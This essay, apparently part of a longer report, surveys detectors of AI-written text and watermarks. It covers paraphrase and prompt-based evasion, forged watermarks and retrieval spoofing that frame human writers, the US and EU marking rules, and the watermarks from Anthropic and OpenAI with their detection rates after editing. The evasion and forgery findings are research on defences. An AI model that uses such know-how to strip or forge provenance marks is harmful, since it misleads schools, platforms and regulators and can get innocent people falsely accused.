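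In 2025, Tufts, Zhao and Li's *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* tested seven detectors, including Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR, on unfamiliar models, subjects and datasets. It also varied the prompts, as a user trying to avoid detection might. Moderate effort was enough to evade the detectors in many cases. With false positives held to 1%, the true positive rate was as low as 0% in some settings.

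These failures are a problem for anyone who relies on detectors, but they don't show that the premise was right. A detector can catch nothing even when the total variation distance is close to 1, because it may be testing for the wrong features. Changing the prompt also changes the distribution that the model writes from, so a detector can fail on a model whose usual style is no more human than before.

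To find out whether newer models are closer to human writing, researchers would have to train an equally strong detector for each generation of model and test it on the same topics and text lengths. The GPT-2 estimates came close to this, but for models that only predicted text. The later tests cover chatbots, but they use ready-made detectors, some built for older models. These tests give good reason to distrust a particular detector on a new model, but they are much weaker evidence that the difference between human and machine writing has disappeared.

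## False accusations, forged watermarks and the rules on marking AI text

The rewriting experiments and the theorem dealt mainly with AI text that detectors miss. Detectors also make the opposite error and label human writing as AI-written. This can happen by chance, or someone can cause it deliberately, which researchers call spoofing.

### Forged watermarks

Sadasivan and colleagues tested spoofing in the same paper as their rewriting attacks. Without the watermark's secret key, they learned enough about a green-list watermark to help a person write text that the detector classified as the model's. The detector's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%, so the forged texts scored higher than the genuinely watermarked ones in almost 99% of comparisons.

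A strict threshold doesn't protect against forgery, because the watermark's theoretical false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 assumes that the writer knows nothing about the green lists, which isn't true of a forger. But the demonstration covered only 181 common English words, one fairly weak model and the simplest form of the watermark, and the group called it a proof of concept.

The group also fooled the retrieval detector every time. A match in the database shows only that the company's model once produced something similar, not which text came first. Sadasivan and colleagues give the example of a teacher trying to frame an innocent student. A student with a dated draft might be able to answer the charge, but only if the school could find out when the matching text entered the database.

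Trained classifiers and zero-shot tests have no watermark to forge, but a short passage that looks machine-written can make them flag the longer human document around it. In a group project, one student's paragraph could get the other students accused of using AI. A forger could also harm a company by writing abusive text and making it look like the output of that company's model.

Goldstein's group had a partial answer. In the January 2023 watermark, each green list depended on one previous token, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledged that an outsider could work out such a rule by observing enough text. For a watermark that a company wants to keep secret, they recommended basing each green list on several previous tokens, an idea already sketched in the January paper. Each added token greatly increases the number of possible contexts, making the rule much harder to discover.

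When each list depends on several tokens rather than one, replacing one word can spoil the evidence at several positions instead of two, which makes the watermark easier to remove. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reduced this problem by letting a single token from the window set each list, so that many changes elsewhere in the window have no effect. But most of their evidence that the watermark survives rewriting comes from experiments with the one-token rule, the version that is easiest to forge.

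### What the two groups advised

The groups gave much the same advice about accusing people. Feizi told the University of Maryland that people often have no way to dispute an accusation from a school or publisher, and warned against relying solely on detectors. He mentioned a detector that had flagged the US Constitution as AI-generated, probably because the Constitution appears so often in training data that models can easily predict its wording.

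Feizi later studied a more ordinary source of false accusations, the use of AI to polish human writing. In 2025 he and Shoumik Saha found that post-hoc detectors frequently flagged such writing as AI-generated even when the polishing was minimal. The detectors also struggled to tell a little AI help from a lot.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues singled out the classroom as a poor place for detection. A false accusation there is serious, they wrote, while even a correct one has "only minuscule benefits" for what students learn. They thought watermarks were better used on social media platforms, as one of several signals for catching spam or fake news, where an error does less harm. They conceded that a sufficiently motivated attacker can break a watermark, but argued that most machine text had been undetectable by default, and that with a watermark, hiding it takes effort.

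Feizi did not want to abandon detection altogether. He said defences needn't be perfect as long as they become harder to break, and suggested other checks, such as verifying the phone numbers behind social media accounts. Huang, from the third Maryland group, said researchers "can't just give up" because a detector makes one mistake, and called for talks with policymakers about regulation.

Feizi's bluntest public remark, "We broke all of them", was about image watermarks. It comes from *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, an October 2023 Wired article reposted by TRAILS, the university's AI institute. Feizi and his coauthors had removed watermarks from AI-generated images and added them to human-made ones. In their paper, they were more hopeful, describing a robust image watermark as "challenging but not necessarily impossible". Goldstein replied that it was "OK to have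 a system that can only detect some things", because it would still catch less skilled fakers.

### From US pledges to an EU law

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and other companies pledged to the White House that they would develop watermarks or similar tools. The pledge covered audio and images but not text. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 included text in its definition of watermarking and told the Commerce Department to study ways of labelling synthetic content. The department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on the available techniques in November 2024. The report imposed no duties, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so neither the pledge nor the order led to a federal requirement to mark generated text.

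The Maryland dispute took place while officials were working on these policies, but the timing doesn't show that it influenced them. One documented connection is that NIST, along with the National Science Foundation, Meta and others, helped fund the research by Feizi's and Huang's groups, according to the University of Maryland. That funding alone is not evidence that their findings shaped NIST's report.

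Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that the content is artificial. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", which means the law doesn't require a watermark that survives every rewrite. How much it does require depends partly on whether AI text can be reliably detected, the question the Maryland groups disputed. The law exempts AI systems that only help with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input.

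The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. According to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*, the companies that agreed to the new rules include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the rules exempt very short text. That exemption suits watermarking, which needs longer passages to work.

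### Anthropic's watermark

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced its text watermark in August 2026. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as an adaptation of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A model normally uses a random number to choose among plausible next words. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine that number. Someone with the key can later check whether a text's word choices match those the key would have produced.

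The Maryland watermark makes green words more likely, while Claude's leaves the probabilities alone and changes only the source of the randomness. Anthropic traces this approach to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and does not mention the Maryland work. Aaronson gives the same origin in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* and says that, as far as he knows, his was the first watermarking proposal for language models, although he never published a paper on it.

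The EU's law is the reason for Anthropic's watermark, but the company uses the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for all 19 models in its table. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

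Anthropic's watermark can show that Claude was probably involved in a text at some point, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported the company's warning that human writing may trigger a detection even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. Two days later, Anthropic added that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's own words for the watermark to be detected.

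The arithmetic of the green-list watermark shows how both statements can be true, although Claude's watermark works differently. Suppose a student writes an essay of 600 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and half of the tokens the model writes are green. If the model changes 60 tokens, the essay should contain about 165 green tokens, compared with 150 expected without a watermark, for a z-score of 1.4. If it changes 300, the count rises to 225 and the z-score to 7.1, well above the usual threshold of 4. If the model translates the whole essay, the z-score would be about 14, even though all the ideas are the student's.

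In the last two cases, the detector would correctly find a watermark, so the result would not be a false positive in the statistical sense. The mistake would be to conclude that the student didn't write the essay, and a more accurate detector wouldn't prevent that mistake.

Access to the detector matters for the same reason. Anthropic offers the detector in a private preview to regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and some others, including educational organisations. Schools can therefore apply, although Goldstein's group thought classrooms had little to gain from detection. Anthropic's two explanations both cover editing and translation, but neither covers forgery or gives detection rates.

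### OpenAI's watermark

OpenAI had a text watermark years earlier but chose not to release it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024), the company said its detector worked well despite small changes such as paraphrasing, but that translating the text or rewriting it with another model made evasion "trivial". OpenAI also worried that it could be unfair to non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing.

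The EU's law changed OpenAI's plans. On 5 October 2026, the company announced a watermark called textGrain in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), while describing text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would carry the watermark in the EU within weeks. Developers anywhere could switch it on for some of the OpenAI models they build on. Outside the EU, ChatGPT text would stay unmarked by default.

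Xiang Li, the first author of the technical report on textGrain, explained the method in an interview with 樊 (2026), published in China Science Daily as *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose the model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys give "warm" a 70% chance, and the other half give it 30%. Across all keys the two words remain equally likely, but someone who knows the key can check whether the text favors the words that key made more likely. Some earlier watermarks fixed the word once the key and the context were set, which could make repeated answers too alike. TextGrain keeps some randomness in the choice and limits how much of it the watermark may use up.

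OpenAI's tests, as Rijo reports them, set a target false positive rate of 1%. On psychology texts, the detector caught about 80% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens and about 95% at 400. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. 樊 reports that in a separate test of editing, the detector caught 92% of unedited 400-token passages. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut that to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

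These figures can be used to estimate how much extra length would help, as Goldstein argues it would. If detector scores follow bell curves of equal width, changing a quarter of the words leaves about 37% of the watermark's strength. By the square-root rule for the z-score, getting back to 92% detection would then take about 3,000 tokens, or well over 2,000 words. The real number is probably higher, because under the same rule, going from 200 to 400 tokens should raise detection from 80% to about 98%, and OpenAI measured 95%.

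Editing also makes each accusation less trustworthy. If ChatGPT wrote 100 of 1,000 essays with the watermark, and each essay was about 400 tokens long, the detector would wrongly flag about 9 of the 900 human essays at the 1% false-positive rate. It would also catch 92 of the ChatGPT essays if they were unedited, so about one flag in eleven would be false. If a quarter of their words had been replaced, it would catch 17, and about one flag in three would be false.

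According to 樊, OpenAI says that a detection can't show how much of a text a person wrote, who owns it or is legally responsible for it, which account produced it, or whether its contents are true. Even a sentence or two that ChatGPT only polished may carry the watermark. Li recommended treating a detection as a reason for a person to investigate, not as a verdict. He expected textGrain to work mainly against people who copy and paste AI text unchanged. Goldstein had said something similar about watermarks in 2023.

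OpenAI restricts its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Li gave another reason, which is that an attacker with unlimited access could keep revising and resubmitting a text until the detector no longer found the watermark. Feizi's group had recorded its lowest detection rates against an attacker with that kind of access. The restriction makes evasion harder, but it also prevents accused students from running the check themselves. Since each company uses its own key and method, a text that passes OpenAI's detector could still have come from Claude or Gemini.
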